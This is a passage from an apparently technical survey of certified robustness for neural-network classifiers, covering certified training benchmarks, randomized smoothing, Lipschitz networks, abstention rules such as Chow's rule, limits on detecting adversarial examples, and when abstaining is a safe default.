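For each method and task, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, including weights, learning rate and training radius. It estimated certified accuracy with fast bounds and kept those that no other combination beat on both measures. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound tool that won VNN-COMP, on some of the resulting networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The main comparison used one seven-layer design, CNN7, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

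The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, at both ends of each curve and near its middle.

| Task and l-infinity radius | Method | Highest clean | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.3 / 54.3 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1 | 77.7 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 83.1 / 60.0 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
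| | MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 79.1 / 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.2 / 28.3 | 56.9 / 32.8 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.4 / 28.7 | 55.1 / 33.8 | 49.7 / 34.8 |
| | SABR | 59.1 / 28.7 | 58.1 / 31.6 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.8 / 32.6 | 55.0 / 34.7 | 51.9 / 35.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.2 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 | 31.9 / 21.8 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.4 / 20.7 | 31.2 / 21.0 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
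| | SABR | 42.3 / 23.1 | 42.1 / 27.4 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.8 / 30.5 | – | 39.8 / 30.7 |

The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy changes along each curve. For SABR at 2/255, giving up the first 1.1 points of clean accuracy raises certified accuracy by 4.1 points, but giving up another 2.1 points raises it by only 0.4. A developer who reports only the highest certified accuracy may therefore have given up clean accuracy for very little gain in certified accuracy.

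The larger radius also requires much more weight on the interval loss. The best α for MTL-IBP was 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255 and 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255. For the six plain IBP networks on CIFAR-10 in the table, the final κ ranged from about 0.18 to 0.89, although most recent work had dropped the ordinary loss altogether. This helps explain why older methods did better than their reputation suggested. At 2/255, the best earlier certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP was 57.1%, with 67.6% clean accuracy. The new search reached 60.9%, with 76.3% clean accuracy.

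Progress at 8/255 has stalled. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy rises from 56.0% with plain IBP, a method from 2018, to 64.6% with MTL-IBP. At 8/255, it rises only from 35.4% to 35.7%, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to half a percentage point. IBP and CROWN-IBP are better choices at this radius for developers who want higher clean accuracy.

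All these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing settings by their scores on the test images. The best of 300 runs owes part of its score to luck, which will not carry over to new images. When the team repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings, the new curves were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The team plotted the gap without giving its size, and some of it may come from having fewer training images. Still, published results for certified training overstate what a deployed network would achieve.

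### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarial training trains a network on the altered images that an attack finds. The resulting network has better clean accuracy than one from certified training and resists known attacks better, but certifiers can prove almost nothing about it. Two papers from 2026 use distillation, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher, here an adversarially trained network of the same design.

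In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains a student model to match the teacher's internal features, the values that feed its last layer. De Palma added this feature matching to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, and averaged the results over six training runs.

| Task and radius | Clean accuracy without → with teacher | Certified accuracy without → with teacher |
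|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 → 81.6 | 63.5 → 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1 → 55.2 | 34.9 → 35.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3 → 43.9 | 26.5 → 27.6 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4 → 28.6 | 13.6 → 14.1 |

The gains are modest but go beyond random variation, except for certified accuracy at 8/255. A teacher without robust training gave worse results.

Melis and colleagues instead train the student on altered images to match the teacher's output probabilities for the originals. Their method, AD-CERT, reached 65.1% certified accuracy and 79.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.8% and clean accuracy was 53.7%.

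In a direct comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.2% certified accuracy and De Palma's method 59.8%. However, all methods there used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own run reached 64.6%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. The two methods seem to be at different points on much the same trade-off curve, with De Palma's giving more clean accuracy and AD-CERT slightly more certified accuracy.

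### The cost of smoothing noise

More noise lets randomized smoothing certify larger radii but lowers its accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that their smoothed classifiers' accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell from 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

Larger models have since reduced this cost without removing it. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report current figures for a system that first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and then classifies the result. They also propose choosing σ separately for each input, since some images tolerate more noise than others. (A 2024 method with a similar name is different.)

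The smoothing theorem assumes that an input and its neighbours receive the same level of noise, σ. If a small change to the image could alter σ, the certificate would fail. Sun and colleagues solve this problem with two votes.

1. A selector network, smoothed with a fixed and large amount of noise, votes on which σ to use. The certifier computes a radius within which that choice stays the same.
2. The classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, votes on the label and gets its own certified radius.
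3. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each vote gets half of the permitted error rate, so the total stays at α.

The ImageNet results below are certified accuracies in percent at different l2 radii, with 10,000 noisy copies per vote.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
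| Chosen per input, same classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Chosen per input, classifier retrained | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the retrained version beats the previous best method for varying σ at medium radii, for example by 48.0% to 41.0% at a radius of 1.0. It also certifies some inputs at a radius of 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. But at every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than the retrained version. On CIFAR-10, the retrained version beats every fixed level at radii of 1.75 (8.8% against 7.3%) and 2.0 (6.7% against 4.9%).

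A system that abstains below one required radius gains little from good results at other radii. On ImageNet, its operator would do better to use the best fixed σ for that radius, which also avoids the second vote that choosing σ per input requires. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, certifying one image took 22.6 seconds with both votes and 14.1 seconds with ordinary smoothing. Choosing σ per input makes more sense for a system that reports a radius with each answer and serves users who require different radii.

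### Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

Lipschitz networks certify a prediction in a single run, but until recently they performed poorly on large photographs. *LipNeXt* (2026), by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, scales them up to two billion weights. Its training procedure moves directly from one orthogonal weight matrix to another, which is faster than computing each matrix with a formula. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, LipNeXt shifts some features by one position instead of using convolutions. Shifting doesn't change distances, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

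Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two l2 radii. The largest network trained for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. The largest trained for a radius of 1.0 had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The best ordinary ImageNet models label about 90% of photographs correctly.

At the larger radius, an earlier Lipschitz network had reached only 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy, so LipNeXt's improvement is substantial. The improvement is less impressive at the smaller radius, where the best earlier network, with 86 million weights and extra training images from a diffusion model, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy. LipNeXt gained half a point there without extra images, but with over twenty times as many weights.

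At a radius of 1.0, smoothing with σ = 0.5 is far more accurate, with 74.4% clean accuracy and 52.4% certified accuracy. But it runs two large models on 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph, and its certificates hold only with high probability.

### Why accuracy falls

The loss of accuracy has three plausible explanations. Images of different classes may lie too close together, loose bounds may force training to restrict the network, and networks may have too little data or capacity to learn stable features.

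Two images with different labels cannot both be certified at radius *r* if they are less than 2*r* apart, so overlapping classes would set a limit that no method could overcome. None of the training studies above measures how often this happens, but it is probably rare at the usual radii. At 8/255, the two images could differ by at most 16 steps out of 255 in any colour value, and a photograph of a frog and one of an aeroplane will almost never be that similar. Overlap could matter more at larger radii, or where small details decide the label.

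The evidence for loose bounds is much stronger. De Palma compared each student network with its teacher, which had the same design and was trained against the same perturbation radius but did not have to be certifiable.

| CIFAR-10 radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| | Student | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
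| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| | Student | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |

At a radius of 8/255, making the network certifiable lowered its clean accuracy by 23 points but its accuracy under attack by only 5. The student had to become a simpler function whose interval bounds stay narrow, which made it worse at telling classes apart. Classes that lie too close together cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy, since the images and radius were the same for both networks, and neither can a lack of training images.

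At 8/255, this loss comes from training, and a better certifier would not recover much of it. The student's certified accuracy is already within about a point of its accuracy under attack, so few of its correct predictions are neither certified nor broken by the attack. At 2/255 the gap is about 6 points, so tighter proofs could help more.

The stall at 8/255 also seems to come from this kind of network rather than from the task. Melis and colleagues quote a result for SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network that sorts its internal values instead of using ReLUs. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 40.4%, higher than that of every ReLU network above, and its clean accuracy is 54.8%. At 2/255, however, it certifies only 56.9%, so it is not a general solution.

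The best evidence on how data and network size limit accuracy comes from Lipschitz networks. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, enlarging LipNeXt raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model raised the clean accuracy of a network with 256 million weights from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Doubling the network's size as well brought clean accuracy to 92.7%, close to that of an ordinary network, and certified accuracy to 55.8%.

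Increasing model size alone also helped on ImageNet. In tests with 400 of its classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers stopped helping after 64. Since 2019, smoothing's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5 has also risen, from 57% to 74%, mainly through better models.

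The benefit of size is less clear for networks trained with interval bounds. Kaulen and colleagues tried narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions of CNN7 at 2/255. The wide version did very well, but more than half of the best SABR results came from the standard one. They allowed only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

### From a published result to a deployed system

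The middle SABR network at 2/255 has 81.96% clean accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy. Suppose a system runs this network on 10,000 unaltered images like those in the test set and answers only when the certifier succeeds.

The network labels 8,196 images correctly, and the certifier succeeds on 6,411 of these, so the system withholds 1,785 correct labels. The other 1,804 predictions are wrong, and the published figures do not include how many of them are certified. If none are, the system answers on 6,411 images, always correctly, and declines 3,589. If all are, it answers on 8,215 images, is right on 78.0% of them, and declines 1,785.

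| Network and certifier | Answered, out of 10,000 | Declined | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SABR at 2/255, up to 1,000 s per image | 6,411–8,215 | 1,785–3,589 | 78.0–100% |
| SABR with earlier settings at 2/255, linear bounds only | 4,629–6,663 | 3,337–5,371 | 69.5–100% |
| MTL-IBP at 8/255 (51.9 / 35.7), up to 1,000 s per image | 3,574–8,387 | 1,613–6,426 | 42.6–100% |

Accuracy on answered inputs exceeds clean accuracy only if the certifier succeeds less often on wrong predictions than on right ones. It probably does, since wrong predictions tend to have smaller margins. In the first row, the certifier succeeds on 78% of the right predictions. If it succeeded on 20% of the wrong ones, the system would answer 6,772 images with 94.7% accuracy. The 20% is an assumption, which researchers could replace with a measurement by running the certifier on the misclassified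 test images too and publishing the certified ratio.

The second row matters for systems that must answer quickly. On the SABR networks from the new search, α,β-CROWN averaged 52 seconds per image at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues also retrained networks with the settings from earlier papers and certified them with linear bounds alone, which take far less time. SABR's certified accuracy was then 46.3%, compared with the 62.8% its developers reported with branch and bound. Plain IBP reached 53.2%. A fast system would therefore give more certified correct answers with IBP, the older method. But IBP's clean accuracy was 67.4%, against 79.7% for SABR, so the labels it withheld would be less useful to a fallback that used them.

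## When to abstain, and when abstaining is safe

A system with a certifier abstains when it cannot prove that a label is stable. Research on abstention began in the 1950s with a different criterion, which was to abstain when the label is too likely to be wrong. That research did not consider attackers, but it shows how to decide when abstaining is better than risking an error.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for abstaining. If the most likely label is right with probability *p*, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*. The system should therefore answer when *p* is above 1 − *c* and abstain when it is below.

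With an abstention cost of *c* = 0.2, the system abstains when the most likely label's probability, *p*, is below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact value of *p*. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96, for example, both lead it to answer. With only two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system should never abstain if *c* is above 0.5.

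This invented example divides 1,000 unaltered inputs into four groups. The model's probabilities are accurate, so a tenth of the labels with a probability of 0.90 are wrong. The last three columns show the results if the system answers on a given group and every group above it.

| Probability of the top label | Inputs | Wrong labels | Coverage | Error rate on answered inputs | Total cost with *c* = 0.2 |
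|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% | 105 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 70% | 3.6% | 85 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 60 | 90% | 9.4% | 105 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 100% | 13.5% | 135 |

The total cost is lowest when the system answers only on the top two groups, as Chow's rule predicts. If abstaining cost only 0.05, the threshold would be 0.95 and the system should answer only on the top group.

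### Error against coverage

Plotting a model's error rate against its coverage gives a curve of all the possible trade-offs between the two. Chow's rule picks one point on the curve for a given *c*. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies abstention to scientific reasoning, summarises the curve by the area under it (lower is better) and by the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage.

The best possible curve comes from accepting every right prediction before any wrong one, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* uses this ideal as a benchmark. The model in the example is right on 865 inputs, so perfect ordering would cut its error rate from 3.6% to zero at 70% coverage. At 90% coverage, it would raise accuracy from 90.6% to 96.1% (865 of 900 answers). Real systems fall short partly because some inputs are ambiguous and partly because their confidence scores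 put inputs in the wrong order. Weak models and changes in the incoming data widen the gap.

Developers often recalibrate a model, which means adjusting its confidence so that labels given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual methods rescale the scores and hardly change their order, so they do little to improve the curve. Scores that use the model's internal features or combine several models help more.

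Recalibration still matters for choosing a point on the curve, because the threshold of 1 − *c* is right only if the estimated probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when these estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Why a confidence threshold fails against an attacker

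The model labelled the altered panda photograph described earlier "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, so under Chow's rule the system would release that label for any *c* above 0.007. The error is in the model's estimate, not in the rule, since the true probability that the picture showed a gibbon was close to zero. But the system has only that estimate, and an attacker can search for changes that raise it just as they search for changes that alter the label.

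Novel inputs, meaning those that resemble little or nothing in the training data, cause similar trouble. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes abstaining on these inputs from abstaining on ambiguous ones. Neural networks are often highly confident on novel inputs. Developers can train them to be less confident, but Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein report in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that an attacker can alter such inputs until the confidence is high again. They broke two published defenses this way.

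A certifier avoids this weakness because it bounds what the model does on the whole perturbation set. But it doesn't measure how likely the label is to be correct. A model might label a blurred photograph "dog" with 55% confidence and "wolf" with 45%, and do the same for every version within the radius. The "dog" label is then certifiable, although 55% confidence implies that it is wrong almost half the time. Another photograph might get a label with 99% confidence but lie so close to a decision boundary that no certifier could certify it. To protect against both uncertainty and attack, a system has to test both confidence and robustness, and abstain if either test fails.

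The two tests overlap, since a model's mistakes tend to lie close to its decision boundaries. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed certified radii for up to 100 inputs of each kind, using a digit-recognition network with 98.62% accuracy. Requiring an l-infinity radius of at least 0.01 (about 2.6/255) rejected 75% of the misclassified unaltered digits and 3% of the correctly classified ones.

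On 10,000 unaltered digits, abstaining at these rates would remove about 104 of the 138 errors and reduce the error rate on answered inputs from 1.4% to about 0.4%. The other 34 or so errors would pass the check, each with a valid certificate. The system would also withhold about 296 correct labels, so nearly three out of four abstentions would be needless.

The same threshold rejected between 95% and 100% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, but Liu and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings, which are designed only to change the label. Strong attacks of this kind search for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the decision boundary, where the certified radius is tiny. An attacker who knows about the threshold can move the input further past the boundary, as Vo and colleagues did to obtain large certified radii for wrong labels. On a CIFAR-10 network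 with 73.66% accuracy, even the default version of one simple attack produced examples whose radii were almost indistinguishable from those of correctly classified photographs.

### The guarantee of runtime certification

Runtime certification provides a guarantee that a confidence threshold does not provide. If the attacker moved the input by at most ε and the certifier succeeds at radius ε, the original input lies in the certified region, so the model gives it the same label as the one released.

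The certifier has to cover the full radius ε. Leino and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a system that certifies only to radius ε/2. If two inputs are at most ε apart and the system answers on both, it gives them the same label, because the point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of each. The system may still abstain on the original and answer on the altered copy.

For example, suppose a model labels negative numbers A and positive numbers B, and an attacker can move an input by up to 1. The attacker moves an input from −0.3, which the model labels A, to 0.6. If the system requires certification at a radius of 0.5, it releases B for 0.6 but would have abstained on −0.3. No two released labels conflict, but the attacker has obtained a label that the original input would not have received. If the system requires certification at a radius of 1, it abstains on 0.6 as well. This gives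 full protection but doubles the width of the strip in which the system abstains, from 1 to 2.

The guarantee also assumes that if one input can be perturbed into another, the second can be perturbed back into the first. This is always true when the perturbation set is defined by a distance. It isn't true when an attacker can add words to a prompt but not remove any. Recovering the original prompt then requires deleting words from the received one, so the certifier has to check deletions, as erase-and-check does.

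A certified label may still be wrong, and the guarantee does not help when the attacker's input is not an altered version of a legitimate one. For example, the model may label malware written from scratch as harmless, with a valid certificate. An attacker can also often make certification fail, so the model is not guaranteed to give an answer.

### Models with an abstain output

The models of Leino and colleagues include the certifier in the network as an extra output. If the model prefers class *j*, the score of this output is the largest value, over all rival classes *i*, of

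*score of i* + (*Kᵢ* + *Kⱼ*) × ε,

where *Kᵢ* and *Kⱼ* are Lipschitz constants for the two scores. Suppose the two leading scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and both constants are 1. With ε = 0.5, the abstain score is 2.6 and the model answers. With ε = 0.8, it is 3.2 and the model abstains. In training, "abstain" is never the right label, so training penalises the model for every image that it cannot certify.

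Other researchers let the network learn where to abstain. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, define two kinds of error.

- Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs on which the model is wrong or abstains.
- Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter so that the model gives a wrong label without abstaining.

A model that always abstains has no adversarial error and 100% natural error. Laidlaw and Feizi minimise natural error + λ × adversarial error. A large λ suits uses in which abstaining does little harm but mistakes do serious harm.

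The baseline is an ordinary robust classifier that abstains on every input within a distance γ of a boundary between labels. To get a wrong answer, an attacker must push the input across the boundary and a further γ beyond it. If the attacker can move inputs by at most ε, a correctly labelled input is safe unless it started within ε − γ of the boundary.

In an invented example, an attacker can change an input by up to 8/255. The network mislabels 10% of inputs. It correctly labels another 15% that lie within 4/255 of a decision boundary, and a further 20% that lie between 4/255 and 8/255 from one.

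| Distance γ within which the model abstains | Natural error | Adversarial error, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 45% |
| 4/255 | 25% | 25% |
| 8/255 | 45% | 10% |

In the last row, runtime certification at the full radius guarantees that only inputs the network already mislabelled can lead to a wrong answer.

Nobody can compute the distance to the boundary quickly for a large network, so Laidlaw and Feizi estimate it by attacking each incoming input. If the attack misses a nearby adversarial example, the system answers when it should abstain.

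Laidlaw and Feizi's main method trains one network to classify and abstain together, using attacks that must change the label and avoid the abstain output. The network had lower natural and adversarial error than the baseline, and it usually abstained on pure noise. They measured adversarial error with six attacks, so the result does not prove robustness against other attacks.

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, combined a learned abstain output with interval bounds. The certifier succeeds on a test image if, for every altered version and every wrong class, either the right class or the abstain output scores higher than the wrong class. The attacker can then make the network abstain but not give a wrong label.

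On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network labelled 44.4% of unaltered images correctly and passed this test on at least 36.4%. At 16/255 the figures were 33.6% and 32.1%. Later training methods have largely matched these results without an abstain output. The MTL-IBP network from the previous section has 51.9% clean accuracy and certifies 35.7% of images at 8/255. Its certificates guarantee that every altered version gets the right label, not just that none gets a wrong one.

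This kind of certificate also requires the true label, so researchers can compute it only for a test set. When deployed, the network runs once and either answers or abstains, with no certificate for that input.

Because a single abstain output may not cover every altered image, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) gave a network several abstain outputs in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. One more layer could merge these into a single output, but each added layer makes interval bounds looser. In a small test with 400 points, a two-layer network with two abstain outputs left 13 points unverified, while a three-layer network with one abstain output left 21 unverified. Adding outputs alone did not help, because training tended to use only a few of them. With a penalty that spread the altered images among the outputs,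 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 5% compared with a single abstain output.

### Whether detecting attacks is easier than resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that any advantage of detecting an adversarial input over classifying it correctly is limited to roughly a factor of two in the perturbation radius.

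A detector is robust on an input at distance ε if it labels the unaltered input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers and is robust at ε/2.

1. Run the detector on the received input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search within ε/2 of the received input for any input on which the detector does give a label, and return that one.

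The search always succeeds when the attacker has moved the input by at most ε/2, because the original is within ε/2 of the moved input and the detector labels it rather than abstaining. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many.

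The search would take far too long for a real neural network, so this classifier is impractical, but Tramèr uses it to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited more by a shortage of data than by computing time. A claim about a detector at ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

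Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any known. One paper's results implied at least 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 2.9. That in turn implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another paper reported success on handwritten digits at a radius larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. At that radius, an attacker could turn one digit into another. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and later attacks broke many of the defenses.

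The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector at ε if it abstains whenever some input within ε/2 of the received one would get a different label. A certifier approximates this rule but sometimes abstains needlessly. For instance, the best MTL-IBP network in the previous section was certified correct on 64.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. If a system releases only labels certified at that radius, no attack of up to 4/255 can make it give a wrong label for those images, though an attack may make it abstain. The system answers correctly on only 64.6% of unaltered images, whereas the network without abstention labels 79.1% correctly.

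Published certified results fit the factor of two closely. Tramèr compared the detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with an ordinary certified classifier at half the radius. The detector reached 37% at 8/255, and the classifier reached 39% at 4/255. At 16/255 and 8/255 respectively, the figures were 32% and 33%. The trained abstain output thus did about as well as a certifier could have done by checking an ordinary classifier, but it needed only one model run per input. Tramèr cautions that the comparison is less informative for certified systems, because more computing time could well produce better certificates.

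Abstention can make a much larger difference when the attacker is limited in direction rather than distance. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) observe that a tiny change to an image can cause a huge change in the network's internal features. Their model therefore lets the attacker move the features any distance, but only in random directions.

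A classifier that cannot abstain does badly against this attacker. It has to divide the whole feature space among its classes, so at least one class gets at most half of any large region. If the attacker moves an input from that class a long way in a random direction, the input lands outside the class about half the time, however far apart the classes are.

A simple defense is to give an input the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise to abstain. Most large perturbations then end far from any training example, so the classifier abstains. To get a wrong label, the attacker has to come within τ of a training example from another class, and the chance that a random direction does this falls rapidly with the number of dimensions. If τ is 1 and the example is 10 away, about 3% of random directions pass close enough in a plane and 0.25% in three-dimensional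 space. In a feature space with hundreds of dimensions the chance is negligible, even with many thousands of training examples. A smaller τ makes the classifier safer but also makes it abstain more often on ordinary inputs.

This does not contradict Tramèr, whose proof requires the perturbation set to contain every point within some distance, which random directions do not. Which result applies to a real system depends on whether its attackers can choose their direction in feature space. Attackers who know the network's weights usually can, at least partly, so the factor of two is the safer assumption against such attackers.

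### Attacks mixed into a stream of inputs

The results so far concern models that have finished training. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that is attacked while it is still learning. The learner receives *T* inputs one at a time, some drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the rest chosen by an attacker. For each input, it predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then sees the true label. It is never told which inputs came from the attacker. Its total error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on inputs from the distribution, so abstaining on an attacker's input adds no error.

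A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep its total error over *T* inputs to the order of log *T*. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge the total can be forced up to the order of √*T*, even when the rule to learn comes from a very simple class. For a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is about 14 errors with the knowledge and 1,000 without it.

In the proof, an attacker divides the stream of *T* inputs into about √*T* blocks, each with inputs from a different distribution, and picks one block at random to be the ordinary one. The learner cannot tell which block this is, so each abstention has about a 1 in √*T* chance of falling on an ordinary input and counting as an error. Each block also contains a rare label that the learner cannot foresee, so each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong. Whether the learner predicts or abstains,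 the expected number of errors is therefore about 1/√*T* per input, or about √*T* in total.

Even so, the error per input shrinks as the stream grows. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, Edelman and Goel give a method whose total error is on the order of *T*^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a stream of a million inputs. Earlier work showed that, without abstention, an attacker who adds correctly labelled training examples can prevent robust learning of such rules, but the attacker in that work could use many examples to spoil a single prediction.

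*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis, corrects some of the earlier proofs for this setting and extends the approach to noisy labels for rules that compare a number with a cut-off. Heinzler also observes that the learner cannot calculate its total error, because nobody tells it which abstentions were on ordinary inputs. Operators of real systems have the same problem when they try to judge from their records whether the system abstains too much. They also rarely learn the true label after every input, as all of these methods require.

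### Abstention as a safe default

The usual argument for abstaining is that a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. To abstain, a system only has to detect that it doesn't have the right answer. Laidlaw and Feizi give the examples of a diagnostic model that requests further tests and a self-driving car that avoids an object it cannot identify, comes to a controlled stop or prompts a person to take over. *Learning with Rejection* gives the example of an automated telephone system that passes a call to a member of staff.

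Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably robust and lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as an optional way to achieve this. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. It sets no rule for when a system should abstain.

These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems built into products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

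Abstaining is a safe default only under certain conditions, which theoretical work tends to assume. Laidlaw and Feizi, Tramèr, Balcan and colleagues, and Edelman and Goel all treat abstaining on an attacked input as harmless, but it may be harmful for a car that needs to know whether the sign ahead is a stop sign.

Abstaining is safe only if the system has a safe alternative. A self-driving car that cannot read a sign can reasonably stop in an empty car park, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. The cost of abstaining, *c* in Chow's rule, therefore changes from moment to moment, and a single threshold will sometimes be badly wrong.

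There must also be enough time to use the alternative. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 70 metres in five seconds. If the driver needs that long to take over, the system has to abstain at least 70 metres before the point where the sign matters, and any time the certifier spends on its proof adds to the distance. An app store that checks a new program overnight doesn't face this time limit.

Finally, abstaining is safe only if it does less harm than an error. Abstention always leads to some action, even if nobody planned it. A login system that refuses access when in doubt has the same effect as one that rejects the user, and a car that ignores a sign it cannot certify drives as if there were no sign. An alarm that stays silent about a possible stroke because it is unsure may do as much harm as one that wrongly reports that the patient is healthy. Operators therefore need to compare the harm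 from the default action with the harm from each kind of error, which may differ greatly between letting malware through and blocking a harmless program, for example.

Chow's rule can quantify this comparison. Suppose a backup model is wrong on 10% of the inputs passed to it, and the delay is as bad as 0.05 of an error. Abstaining then has an expected loss of 0.15 per input. Suppose also that the main model's uncertified labels are right 99% of the time on unattacked inputs and always wrong on attacked ones. If a share *a* of the uncertified inputs has been attacked, releasing those labels has an expected loss of *a* + 0.01 × (1 − *a*) per input, which exceeds 0.15 once *a* is above about 14%.

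Below that share, the system would make fewer harmful mistakes by answering even when the proof fails. An operator who abstains on every failed proof is in effect assuming that attacks are common, or that the errors an attacker would choose do far more harm than ordinary ones. The second assumption is often reasonable, since attackers aim for the errors that benefit them most. But answering despite failed proofs when attacks are rare gives attackers a reason to attack more often, so the share of attacked inputs observed under one policy is a poor guide to the share under another.

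## Falling back on a second model or a costlier check

The drawback of declining an input depends on what handles it next. Lorenz and colleagues divide the fallbacks listed in the first section by what the system gives up. Backup models and hand-written rules always supply an answer, though usually a worse one. The extreme case is a constant answer, which no attacker can influence because it ignores the input. Slower certifiers and human reviewers keep the answers as good but take more time or money. Refusing to act belongs in this second group, since the system is then unavailable for that input.

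### Average utility and average cost

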